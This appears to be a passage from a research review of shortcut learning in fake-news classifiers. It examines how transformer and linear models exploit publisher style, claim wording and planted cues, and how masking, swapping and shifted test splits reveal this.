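When labels are assigned to sites arbitrarily, a model can do well on new articles only by learning something that identifies their publisher. In an undergraduate thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Incorporating Nuance, Complexity, and Interpretability to Misinformation Detection*, Goworek (2023) instead shuffled the labels one article at a time, which also broke the link between label and publisher. BERT then learned only to give every article the most common label, so its 81% accuracy equalled that label's share of the corpus.

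Zhou and colleagues conclude that their models bypass the real task and memorise site identities. The experiment doesn't quite show this. RoBERTa can recognise sites when nothing else would help, but with the true labels it may have had other ways to reach the same answers. It is safer to conclude that a model that only recognised sites could score about 95%, so a score of 96.94% is hardly evidence that a model does more than that.

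When the sites' labels were shuffled, both models lost about 11 points with titles alone. Sites with the same actual rating may share topics or a tone, so a model can label them correctly without telling them apart, and shuffling removes that advantage. With the full article, RoBERTa lost only two points, probably because a whole article contains enough to identify most sites individually.

The scores don't show what identifies a site, which could be the outlet's name, a standing phrase such as "read more", the punctuation or the subjects it covers. An auditor could narrow this down by masking the outlets' names in every article and rerunning the experiment. The test also needs several publishers in each class, and ISOT's real articles all come from Reuters, which leaves almost nothing to shuffle.

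### Part of the input withheld

Schuster and colleagues gave BERT FEVER's claims without the evidence, and it still got 61.7% of the labels right, well above guessing. Eight of the top ten phrases on their list for "refuted" were more reliable in the held-out claims than in the training claims. "Yet to" went with "refuted" in 90% of its training occurrences and 96% of its held-out ones, "refused to" in 87% and 97%, and "failed to" in 88% and 96%. The top ten phrases for "supported" were all less reliable in the held-out claims, but each still went with that label more often than the one in three expected by chance. A model that learned such phrases would therefore still benefit from them on the usual test.

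*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the comparison with RoBERTa. The model reached 61.50% accuracy on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.93% from the claim with its evidence. Without the claims that had too little evidence to judge, the figures were 79.09% and 92.24%. On two other fact-checking datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the claim-only model beat the one that also received a second sentence, because the second sentence in those datasets isn't evidence. Like the claim-only model, a fake-news classifier that reads only the article has no evidence to check it against.

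A claim-only score doesn't show whether a model that also receives evidence falls back on the wording of the claim. To test that, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set. They took a claim and its evidence and wrote a second pair, with the same label, that states the contrary facts. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four examples:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
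|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He spent 13 seasons with the Lakers | refuted |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He played only for the Giants | refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He played only for the Giants | supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He spent 13 seasons with the Lakers | supported |

Each claim and each piece of evidence now occurs once with each label. "Did not" therefore doesn't predict the label, and a model that ignores the evidence can only get 50% accuracy. Gardner and colleagues later called for this balance for every word in a language task.

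The symmetric set has 956 examples built from 239 original pairs. The accuracy of BERT, trained on FEVER with the evidence, fell from 86.2% on the ordinary held-out pairs to 58.3% on the symmetric ones. NSMN, the leading system of the time, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) later reported a similar fall with BERT, from 85.61% to 55.13%. So on the symmetric pairs, models given the evidence did only a little better than a model without it would have done.

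The fall probably has more than one cause. Many of the new examples contradict the facts. For instance, one claim calls the English actor Tim Roth American, and its evidence agrees. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have got such examples wrong because they conflicted with what it had learned there, not because it relied on giveaway phrases. Schuster and colleagues wanted to rule out reliance on both, which is reasonable for a fact-checking benchmark, but the fall therefore can't be attributed to wording alone. They also drew the original pairs from those that NSMN had classified correctly, so the set is not a random sample of FEVER.

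The method works by recombining two inputs, so it doesn't transfer easily to a corpus of articles. An auditor can still withhold the title or the body, but each part contains both the shortcuts and any legitimate clues.

### Scores for individual words

Attribution methods divide a single prediction among the words of the text. The best known is SHAP, which Koloski and colleagues used on a classifier built from decision trees. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a way to share out a payout among players according to their contributions. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payout. Word i gets the value

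φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of words, S runs over every set of the other words, and f(S) is the model's output when it sees only the words in S. In plain terms, SHAP reveals the words one by one in every possible order and averages the change that each word brings.

Suppose a model gives an article a 50% probability of being real when its input includes neither "reuters" nor "said", 90% when it includes either one, and 95% when it includes both. Adding "reuters" first raises the probability by 40 points, and adding it second raises it by 5, so its value is the average, 22.5 points. "Said" has the same value, and the two values add up to the full 45-point rise. A 300-word article has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of words, far too many to test, so the software estimates the values from a sample.

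In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers applied SHAP to a DistilBERT model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 articles from NELA-GT-2019. The model was 91% accurate on a random split but did much worse on publishers it hadn't seen. To check first whether SHAP could be trusted, they also ran it on a logistic regression trained on the same articles, because a linear model's weights can be read directly.

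The regression and SHAP rankings agreed poorly. Their overlap peaked at 59% among the 17 most important features and was below 40% among the top 50. The regression's top 50 included the outlet names "ap", "natural news", "cnsnews", "breitbart", "msnbc", "cnn" and "rt", none of which were in SHAP's top 50. SHAP ranked "tass", the Russian news agency, 30th, whereas the regression ranked it third. Of the 32 features that only SHAP ranked in its top 50, 20 were function words such as "in", "it" and "had", or combinations of them. One of these was "the", which the regression ranked 6,557th.

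Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP might not suit text. Some of the disagreement, though, is what the arithmetic would produce even if SHAP worked perfectly. For a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, the value of a word is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the word's weight, xᵢ its value in this text and x̄ᵢ its average over all texts. Bašić and colleagues ranked words by the average size of φᵢ over the whole dataset. Take an outlet name with a weight of 5 that appears in 1% of texts, and a function word with a weight of 0.5 that appears in half of them, and let x be 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The averages are 5 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.10 for the name and 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the function word. The function word ranks higher, although the name almost decides the label wherever it occurs. PMI and LMI disagree over rare words in a similar way.

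In a linear model, the same word can be a top contributor to "reliable" in one article and to "unreliable" in another, because φᵢ changes sign when the word is rarer in a text than it is on average. They noticed this pattern and call it impossible for a linear model. An auditor looking for shortcuts should average a word's values only over the texts that contain it, which would bring the outlet names back to the top of the ranking.

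For DistilBERT, Bašić and colleagues read several dozen explanations of single predictions. Function words were prominent again, and in one article 10 of the 20 top features were punctuation marks. In a report on a figure skating championship, "skating" pushed the prediction towards "unreliable" in the title and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. They doubt that the model treats the word so differently in such similar contexts. The model might, since a transformer's response to a word depends on its position and neighbours, but a reader can't check this from the explanation.

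In *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection*, Lee (2022) removed "(Reuters) -" from the ISOT articles, put a linear layer on top of BERT, and scored each word by how strongly its final vector pointed towards a class. In the articles that Lee shows, the top-scoring 10% of words were mostly formal words in real articles, and informal words and punctuation marks such as "@", "&" and "!" in fake ones. This fits the contrast between a news agency's house style and that of websites. But the pattern comes from highlighted examples, and each of BERT's final vectors contains information from the whole text, so a high score at "!" doesn't prove that the exclamation mark caused it.

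Punctuation comes up in both studies, but word lists usually omit it. Verma's linear models did not receive it as input, while DistilBERT did, so an auditor who relies on word lists could miss a cue available only to the transformer. Attribution is a good way to find candidate cues, which the auditor then has to test by changing the text.

### Planted cues

In *Truth over Tricks*, researchers planted cues instead of searching for existing ones. They had a language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite the true and false texts in 16 misinformation datasets. One version varied whether the words were simple or complex, and others varied the sentiment, the tone, or the supposed age or gender of the writer. In the training texts, one variant was paired with the label "real" and the other with "misinformation", and in the test texts the pairing was reversed.

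This table gives the average accuracy over the 16 datasets for two pretrained transformers, BERT and DeBERTa, and for two language models that received the text with a prompt and no training:

| Planted cue | BERT (%) | DeBERTa (%) | Mistral, prompted (%) | Llama 3, prompted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 80.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Word choice | 7.0 | 6.4 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| Tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
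| Sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Writer's age | 73.4 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| Writer's gender | 74.3 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

DeBERTa would have stayed near 80% accuracy if it had ignored the planted wording, and guessing would have given 50%. Its accuracy of 6.4% means it followed the wording in almost every case.

The rows for age and gender work as an accidental control. When people tried to tell from the rewritten texts which age or gender the model had been imitating, their agreement with the right answer was close to chance (a kappa of 0.035, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.902 for word choice, tone and sentiment. The age and gender texts had been through the same kind of rewriting but contained almost no cue, and accuracy on them fell by only four to six points, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the collapse. Rewriting also mostly didn't change whether the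 texts were true, since human judges could still label 91.2% of them correctly.

The researchers trained DeBERTa to detect misinformation, using texts with planted sentiment, and then tested it on two ordinary sentiment datasets. Its accuracy on them rose by up to 26.7%, so the training had unintentionally made it better at classifying sentiment.

However, the researchers froze BERT and DeBERTa and trained only a small classifier head on the transformers' output vectors, so the experiment doesn't test fine-tuned transformers. Fine-tuning would also have changed the transformers' own weights, and could have made them follow the cue as closely. Verma's fine-tuned DistilBERT lost more ranking ability than a linear model when the topics changed, which gives no reason to think that fine-tuning protects a model.

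The cue was also artificial, and the researchers made it a strong one. In a test closer to an ordinary corpus, they left the texts unchanged and chose the training and test sets so that an existing feature, such as topic, went with opposite labels in the two. The results were much more mixed. With topic as the feature, DeBERTa's score fell from 73.9% to 47.8% on Twitter15 and only from 100% to 94.3% on PolitiFact, while on the Celebrity corpus it rose from 63.2% to 78.9%. Some of this is probably noise, because the test sets seem to be tiny. Scores such as 47.6% and 9.5% on one dataset match 10 and 2 correct answers out of 21.

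The prompted models' scores hardly changed. Nobody had trained these models on the labelled texts, so they had no opportunity to learn the planted link. This is a simpler explanation than the one in *Truth over Tricks*, which attributes the result to a grasp of deeper meaning. The prompted models also started much lower, only 4 to 9 points above guessing. Both are from 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a current language model could do.

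### A contrary finding from error patterns

Goworek's thesis reaches the opposite conclusion about transformers, that BERT depends less on the arbitrary statistics of its training data than logistic regression does. The models classified articles as "true", "fake" or "satire", using a corpus that combined ISOT with articles from a data-science competition and a satire dataset. On 49,374 unseen articles, BERT made 926 errors and logistic regression made 2,820. About 81% of the articles were true, and calling a fake or satirical article true accounted for 74% of logistic regression's errors and 62% of BERT's. Goworek infers that logistic regression relies on simple statistics, such as the size of each class, while BERT uses linguistic knowledge from its pretraining.

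That is evidence about class sizes more than about words. Goworek never removed or changed a word to see whether BERT's answer would change. BERT's lower error rate could also come from recognising publishers better, which was possible in this corpus because the cleaning had left in the name "Reuters", one of the words that the regression associated most strongly with true articles. Both models had their highest error rate on articles about US elections, 3.3% for BERT and 8.1% for the regression, and two thirds of all the fake articles were on that topic.

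### Masking and swapping the corpus's own words

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a word is to remove it from the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Fake News Detection Using Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Based Models*, tried this on the COVID-19 posts that Patwa's team had collected. Their best model, a fine-tuned BERT with further layers on top, had an accuracy of 96.14%. They counted the words in the posts that it classified as fake and deleted the most frequent ones from the input. They reported that performance didn't change, but gave no figures for the second run.

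The model may not rely on those words, or it may rely on them while other words in the post give it the same information. In the SHAP example above, "reuters" and "said" were each worth 22.5 points, yet deleting either one lowers the probability only from 95% to 90%. Deleting both lowers it to 50%. A model can depend heavily on a group of words even when deleting any one of them has little effect, just as deleting the ten strongest words had little effect on Verma's linear model.

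The deleted words may also have been the wrong ones, since the top-ten lists for both classes include "covid19", "people" and "new". With only 856 test posts, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 96.14% is about ±1.3 points, so a real loss of half a point would be easy to miss.

Haroon's length test on the Urdu corpus Ax-to-Grind has the same problem. Cutting every article to 50 words lowered F1 only from 0.929 to 0.922, and Haroon infers that the length difference between the classes had inflated the score only slightly. But the real articles average 35 words, so many fake ones would still be longer after the cut. The cut also kept any class-specific words in the first 50.

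When the auditor removes the words also matters. Verma deleted the name "Reuters" before training, so DistilBERT could learn to use other traces of the agency. Its F1 of 0.9993 shows that the label can still be predicted without the name, but not whether a model trained with the name would use it. To test that, an auditor should train the model with the name included and change only the test texts.

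A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because removing words leaves broken sentences unlike those in the training texts, and a model may do worse on them whichever words are missing. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of mental-health posts, addresses this with a control. In one condition, it replaced the words with their parts of speech, and in the control it also scrambled the parts of speech. For one version of the classifier, macro F1 on a set of tweets fell by 0.034 in the first condition and by 0.080 in the control.

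On a second set of posts, removing the words made almost no difference (−0.006), but the 95% interval ran from −0.037 to +0.023, so a loss of more than three points remains possible. Wang and colleagues did not report an interval.

A sound test on a fake-news corpus would combine these precautions:

1. Choose the class-specific words from the training texts, using LMI and a corrected z threshold, and leave the test texts out of the choice.
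2. In each test text, replace those words with the model's mask token, without retraining the model.
3. In a second copy of each text, mask the same number of neutral words, meaning words about as frequent as the first group but equally common in both classes.
4. Compare the two accuracies. Resample the articles to get an interval, and repeat with several random choices of neutral words and several training runs.
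5. Repeat with larger groups, such as 10, 50, 100 and 500 words, masking each group together so that redundant cues disappear at the same time.
6. Swap words between the classes in ways that can't affect the truth, and count how many predictions change.

A model's reliance on class-specific words can be measured as its accuracy with neutral words masked minus its accuracy with class-specific words masked. Suppose a model scores 96% on intact texts, 94% with neutral words masked and 83% with class-specific words masked. Masking the class-specific words lowers accuracy by 13 points, of which about two come from damage to the text and the other 11 from reliance on those words. If the model scored 94% on both masked versions, it would be treating the class-specific words like any others.

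Swapping a word gives stronger evidence than masking it because the text stays natural and the new word is typical of the opposite label. In the COVID-19 posts, "#covid19" is more typical of real posts and "covid" of fake ones, so an auditor can exchange the two without changing the claim. In Horne17, an auditor can do the same with "Mr. Trump", which is more typical of real stories, and "Donald Trump", which is more typical of fake ones. In ISOT, an auditor can add a Reuters dateline to the top of a fake story. The story is still false, so if the model's label changes from fake to real, the dateline caused the change.

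Ravuru and Srivastava come closest to this protocol, although they studied language inference, toxic comments and sentiment, not fake news. They had a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a given text. They kept the patterns that were associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. Before editing any text, they looked at examples that contained a pattern but whose correct label was not the pattern's usual one. A model that relies on the pattern should wrongly predict that usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern.

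ISOT has almost no such examples, since only about nine fake articles contain "(Reuters)". An auditor would have to create them by swapping.

Next, GPT-4o edited each text as little as possible to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. People who read 100 of the accepted edits found that 94 had kept the label. For each edited text, Ravuru and Srivastava measured the change in the model's probability for the label that goes with the pattern:

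Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A pattern counted as used if the average Δp was below −0.03 and the change was significant in a paired t-test. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six. Three patterns associated with the "contradiction" label reliably affected BERT's predictions but had no clear effect on RoBERTa's in any of three training runs. Two transformers trained on the same data can therefore rely on different words, so an auditor has to test the model that will be used.

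On two sets of film reviews, the same procedure found that BERT used none of the 13 testable patterns, although their odds ratios averaged about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are central to the task. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive must express the praise differently, and a model that has learned to recognise praise should give the same answer. This suggests the test can distinguish a model that relies on particular words from one that relies on their meaning.

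Removing "never" from a sentence can change what it implies, so each edit needed a check. The editing step is easier with news, because deleting an agency's name or replacing "covid" with "#covid19" can't make a false report true.

The method has two limits. When a text contains several patterns, the edit removes them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each one alone. The method also handles only patterns simple enough to write as a short program, which excludes topic and style. Verma found that the shortcut in ISOT was a whole manner of writing, so swapping a few words might leave most of it in place. An auditor could test this with the rewriting step from *Truth over Tricks*, using a language model to rewrite Reuters stories in the style of the flagged websites, and the websites' stories in the style of Reuters, with every factual statement unchanged. If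 the predictions followed the style, the model would be classifying by the outlet's style, regardless of which words the attribution scores had picked out.

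## Testing on unseen publishers, topics and corpora

Unlike masking and swapping, which change the words in a text, a shifted test changes which texts the model has to classify. If a model relies on wording that predicts the label only in its training corpus, its score should fall on texts where that wording no longer predicts the label.

A rule that labels a text real only if it contains the name "Reuters" is nearly perfect on ISOT. In a corpus without Reuters stories, it labels every text fake, so its accuracy equals the share of fake texts. A model that relied on signs of falsehood that apply to news in any corpus would be as accurate there as on ISOT.

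### Building the four splits

An auditor can build a shifted test in four ways:

| What changes | How to build the test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Assign whole sites to training, validation or test, then place all of a site's articles in its part | Several publishers in each class |
| Topic | Train on some subjects and test on others | Both classes on each side |
| Date | Sort the texts by date, train on the earliest and test on the latest | Classes that overlap in time |
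| Corpus | Train on one corpus and test on another | Comparable labels and no shared articles |

ISOT fails the first requirement because all its real articles come from one publisher. The last requirement is easy to overlook. Hoy and Koulouri point out in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* that public corpora circulate under several names. ISOT, for example, is also on Kaggle as "Fake and Real News", so a researcher could train on one copy and test on the other without noticing.

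### Unseen publishers

Zhou and colleagues split the 2018 edition of NELA by site and repeated the experiment with five random assignments of sites. Each part had equal numbers of articles from both classes, so guessing gets 50%:

| Model | Input | Random split (%) | Unseen sites (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | title | 77.45 | 67.18 | 4.13 |
| RoBERTa | title | 85.22 | 70.40 | 4.28 |
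| RoBERTa | title and article | 96.94 | 80.36 | 11.91 |

The model that read whole articles had the largest drop in score, which makes sense if it had been recognising sites, since an article contains more of a site's habits than a title does. The same model also scored about 95% when the sites' labels were scrambled. But 80% is still far above guessing, so something it learned carried over. It may have learned real signs of careless reporting, or a style and choice of subjects that many unreliable sites share.

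The standard deviation matters as much as the average. RoBERTa scored above 90% in its best run and below 60% in its worst, so an auditor who tried only one assignment of sites could have got either result. Even with five runs, the standard error of the mean is about five points.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that some sites are easier to classify because they resemble sites in the training set. For each test site with at least 100 articles, they divided its distance from the nearest training site with the opposite label by its distance from the nearest one with the same label. A high ratio means the site is much closer to a training site with its own label than to any with the opposite label. The ten sites that RoBERTa classified best averaged 11.59, and the ten it classified worst averaged 5.79. Three other distance measures gave the same pattern.

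This evidence is weaker than it looks because Zhou and colleagues measured distances between RoBERTa's final vectors, which are also the input to its classification layer. A site that RoBERTa classifies correctly is therefore almost bound to lie near training sites with the same label. Distances based on word frequencies, or on a model that had never seen the labels, would be a better test. The explanation is still plausible, and Zhou and colleagues draw a practical consequence from it. New unreliable sites probably differ from old ones, so a detector's accuracy on them is likely to be at the lower end of the range. For sites that already have a rating, a simple list would be enough, with no need for a classifier.

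Combining predictions for articles from the same site helps somewhat. Giving each site the label that RoBERTa predicted for most of its articles was correct for 85.14% of sites, compared with 69.29% for always choosing the more common label. Accuracy was worse for sites with fewer than 100 articles, but RoBERTa also got many sites with more than 1,000 articles wrong. If a site's style resembles that of the opposite class, RoBERTa repeats the same error on additional articles.

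RoBERTa's errors also depended on subject. Words from sports stories were typical of the titles it classified correctly, and words from political stories were typical of those it got wrong. Its average score over all subjects therefore probably overstates how well it does on politics, where a detector matters most.

### Unseen topics

Verma used ISOT's subject labels to split the articles by topic, training on real articles labelled politicsNews and fake ones labelled News, politics or left-news, and testing on real articles labelled worldnews and fake ones labelled Government News, US_News or Middle-east. The validation articles, used to choose which version of a model to keep, came from the training subjects, because someone who deploys a detector has no labelled articles on topics that haven't come up yet.

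Verma compared the best linear model with a fine-tuned DistilBERT, after removing duplicates and the agency's name:

| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, unseen topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 |
| Test F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| Test F1 at the best possible cut-off | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9997 | 0.8023 |
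| Test F1 with the share of fakes matched | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

DistilBERT did better than the other model on the random split but worse on every test measure on unseen topics, even though its validation F1 was slightly higher in the unseen-topic run. Choosing between the two models in the usual way would have meant picking the wrong one for new topics.

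The test F1 scores are hard to compare directly, because F1 depends on the share of fake articles, which was 46.1% in the random test set and 11.9% in the topic test set. A model with the same error rates on both would score lower on the topic test set.

To separate this effect from a real loss of ability to tell the classes apart, Verma kept all of the roughly 1,310 fake test articles and drew about 1,530 real ones at random, which restored the original 46.1% share of fakes. The linear model's F1 averaged 0.9427 over 20 draws. Verma concludes that most of its 18-point fall came from fakes being rarer and a badly placed cut-off, and only a small part from a loss of ability.

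Neither the higher error rates nor the smaller share of fakes explains most of the 18-point fall in F1 by itself, and how much of the fall one attributes to each depends on which change one makes first. The linear model wrongly flagged 0.6% of real articles on the random split and, judging from Verma's figures, about 5.5% on unseen topics. F1 would have fallen by about five points if only the error rates had changed, and by two points, to about 0.97, if only the share of fakes had changed. The combined fall is larger because the two changes multiply each other. There were nine times as many false alarms per real article, and many more real articles per fake.

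Average precision also depends on the share of fakes, though Verma treats it as unaffected. Any imperfect ranking scores lower when fakes are rarer, so some of the 5-point and 13-point falls come from the change in class mix. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the class mix. It fell by about one point for the linear model and three and a half for DistilBERT, so DistilBERT still lost more, but both falls are smaller than those in average precision.

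DistilBERT ranked the articles well but had an F1 of only 0.259, because it labelled about 77% of the real articles fake, along with 99.9% of the fake ones. Calling everything fake would have given an F1 of 0.213. The model's scores for nearly all articles had moved towards "fake", though fakes still tended to score higher than real articles. A better cut-off would have raised F1 to 0.80, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics.

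The real articles in the test came from Reuters, as in training, so a model that had learned only the agency's house style should still have recognised them. DistilBERT mislabelled most of them, which suggests that it relied heavily on what Reuters stories about American politics have in common, such as their subject matter or the habits of one desk. This fits the word lists, where names from American politics appear alongside weekdays and "said", but it fits less well with Verma's view that the model mainly learned the publisher's signature.

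Verma repeated the DistilBERT experiment with five random seeds, which change the order of the training articles and other chance parts of training. Mean F1 (± standard deviation) was 0.9999 ± 0.0001 on validation data but 0.2575 ± 0.0235 on unseen topics. Average precision on unseen topics was 0.8610 ± 0.0567, and the best run reached 0.9232, below the linear model's 0.9475.

That best run did beat logistic regression, another linear model, which had an average precision of 0.9018 on unseen topics and an F1 of 0.6996. So the size of the transformer's disadvantage depends on which linear model it is compared with. Verma also trained only one kind of transformer, for two epochs (passes through the data) and without tuning its settings.

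### Why a date split can miss the problem

Researchers often recommend splitting by date, because a detector in use always classifies news published after it was trained. Verma tried this on the part of ISOT's date range in which both classes have articles, training on the earliest 70% and testing on the latest 20%. With the share of fakes matched, the linear model's F1 was 0.9914, nearly the same as on the random split. DistilBERT's unadjusted F1 was 0.9922.

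The same publishers appeared before and after the cutoff date. Splitting by date changes the events covered but not the publishers' house styles, so a model that relies on those styles keeps its score.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar over a longer period. They trained RoBERTa on NELA articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019. Accuracy showed no clear relation to the time gap. They had expected that a model might remember events, such as the trade agreement between the US, Canada and Mexico, which more than 60 sources covered in over 100 articles within two days in October 2018. But reliable and unreliable sites often cover the same event, so remembering it may not help much. They add that a longer gap or an upheaval such as COVID-19 could change the result.

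A date split is still useful for finding names that are only temporarily associated with one label, the diachronic bias that Murayama's team described. ISOT is poorly suited to this test because the dates of its two classes overlap for only about two years.

A fall in score between years can have causes other than time. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on the 2019 edition of NELA and got a macro F1 of 0.787 on held-out articles from that edition and 0.613 on the 2020 edition. But the share of articles labelled fake also rose from 22% to 52% between the editions, and the number of sources grew from 261 to 519, so unseen publishers could account for much of the loss. Zhou and colleagues recommend splitting by site and date together, which guards against both unseen publishers and changes over time but doesn't show which one caused a fall.

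### Whole corpora: models trained on ISOT

Testing on a different corpus usually changes the publishers, topics and dates at once. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on each of four corpora and tested it on three of them. "Kaggle" here is a set of about 26,000 articles from a competition on that site:

| Trained on | Macro F1 on Kaggle | Macro F1 on FakeNewsNet | Macro F1 on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
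| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The model trained on ISOT had the best score on its own corpus and the worst scores elsewhere. On Kaggle, it had an accuracy of 54.8% and a macro F1 of 0.354, the same as a rule that gives every article the same label. On FakeNewsNet, where only a quarter of the articles are fake, its accuracy was 28.5%, so it must have labelled most articles fake. The "Reuters" rule would behave almost the same way.

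The model trained on NELA did well on ISOT, scoring higher than on NELA itself. This doesn't prove that it can judge truth, because NELA covers hundreds of sites and the model could have learned the style of mainstream newspapers and news agencies, which would make ISOT's Reuters stories easy to pick out.

Kishi and colleagues also trained BERT on each small corpus together with NELA's publisher labels. Macro F1 on the other corpora rose by 27.0 points on average, while F1 on the model's own corpus fell by 0.7 points. With ISOT as the small corpus, the model scored 0.704 on Kaggle and 0.589 on FakeNewsNet, close to the 0.671 and 0.600 from NELA alone, so nearly all of the improvement came from NELA. NELA's texts didn't help much without its labels. A version that used them only to make the model's predictions more stable scored 0.401 on Kaggle and 0.232 on FakeNewsNet.

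Verma tested models trained on all of ISOT on LIAR, a corpus of short political statements that PolitiFact had checked. The test set has 1,267 statements, 43.6% of them fake after Verma grouped LIAR's six ratings into two:

| Model | ROC-AUC on LIAR |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.540 |
| Best linear model on ISOT | 0.562 |
| DistilBERT | 0.569 |

Random ranking gets 0.5. Labeling every statement real gives 56.4% accuracy, which none of the three matched. Every statement contains at least one word from the ISOT vocabulary, so the linear models always had some input.

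The near-chance scores on LIAR are weak evidence of what the model learned from other data, because even models trained on LIAR do badly. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, trained and tested models on LIAR-PLUS, an extended version of the corpus. Logistic regression got an F1 of 0.56 and DeBERTa 0.63. Verma also notes that the average text length drops from 415 words to 18, so the test changes the kind of text as well as its source.

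### Whole corpora: COVID-19 posts and ten datasets at once

Bang and colleagues trained transformers on the COVID-19 posts that Patwa's team collected and tested them on Tweets-19, a second set of tweets about the disease. RoBERTa-large, their best model on the original test set, fell from a weighted F1 of 98.13% to 33.65%. Weighted F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size.

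Only 28 of the 200 tweets in the main Tweets-19 test set are fake. The model caught 99% of them but also flagged about 80% of the real tweets, so only 17% of the tweets it flagged were fake. Calling every tweet real would have given a weighted F1 of about 79%. A model that had learned to recognise the official bulletins among the real training posts would flag most other tweets as fake.

RoBERTa-large transferred better when trained on less of the corpus. With a random 64 of the 6,420 training posts, it reached 89.09% on the original test set and 45.45% on Tweets-19. Without fine-tuning, it got 46.24% on Tweets-19, but that figure is mostly luck because the classification layer was untrained. All of these scores are rough because there are so few fake tweets, but the difference between 98% and 34% is too large to be noise.

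Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran the broadest test, with ten English datasets. They trained each model on nine of them and tested it on the tenth. The table compares the transformer DeBERTa under this regime with DeBERTa trained on the dataset itself. The last column is for Qwen3-32B, which received only a prompt:

| Dataset | DeBERTa, trained on this dataset (F1) | DeBERTa, trained on the other nine (F1) | Qwen3-32B, prompted (F1) |
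|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Islamic issues | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Fake news and satire | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| War in Syria | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Horne (2016 election) | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| COVID-19 posts | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| ISOT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Notre-Dame fire | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| PolitiFact | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

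DeBERTa's average falls from 0.83 to 0.60, which may be partly due to the mix of training texts. Dell'Oglio and colleagues didn't reduce the large datasets, and ISOT supplies about 62% of all the texts, so a model trained on the pool could learn mostly ISOT's shortcuts.

When a model trained on a single corpus, more training data didn't ensure better results on other datasets. DeBERTa averaged 0.47 on the other general-interest datasets when trained on ISOT's 44,000 articles, compared with 0.68 when trained on 500 articles of celebrity gossip.

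Qwen3, the prompted model, had no training labels to learn shortcuts from, and it averaged 0.73, higher than the transferred DeBERTa. Its training data may also have helped, because all ten datasets cover events up to 2021 and the data could include the fact-checks themselves. Dell'Oglio and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

### Do transformers fall further than simple models?

On unseen topics in ISOT, the transformer fell further. Other corpora give a mixed answer. Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Transforming Fake News*, trained models on ISOT and tested them on Combined Corpus, a set of nearly 80,000 articles on a wider range of topics, and then did the reverse:

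| Model | F1, ISOT to ISOT | F1, ISOT to Combined Corpus | F1, Combined Corpus to ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.612 | 0.737 |
| DistilBERT | 0.989 | 0.655 | 0.750 |
| BERT | 0.989 | 0.702 | 0.610 |
| DeBERTa | 0.989 | 0.695 | 0.695 |

When trained on ISOT and tested on Combined Corpus, all three transformers scored higher than logistic regression. When trained on Combined Corpus and tested on ISOT, only DistilBERT did, by about one point. Hoy and Koulouri warn that Combined Corpus merges other datasets and may include ISOT. If it does, some test articles were also in the training set, and all of the transfer scores are too high.

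*How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023) used only titles and short statements from five corpora. Transformers scored highest within each corpus, but two simple models that combine many small decision trees did best on corpora they had not been trained on. One of them, AdaBoost, got an F1 of at least 74.8% on both FakeNewsNet and a COVID-19 corpus after training on other data.

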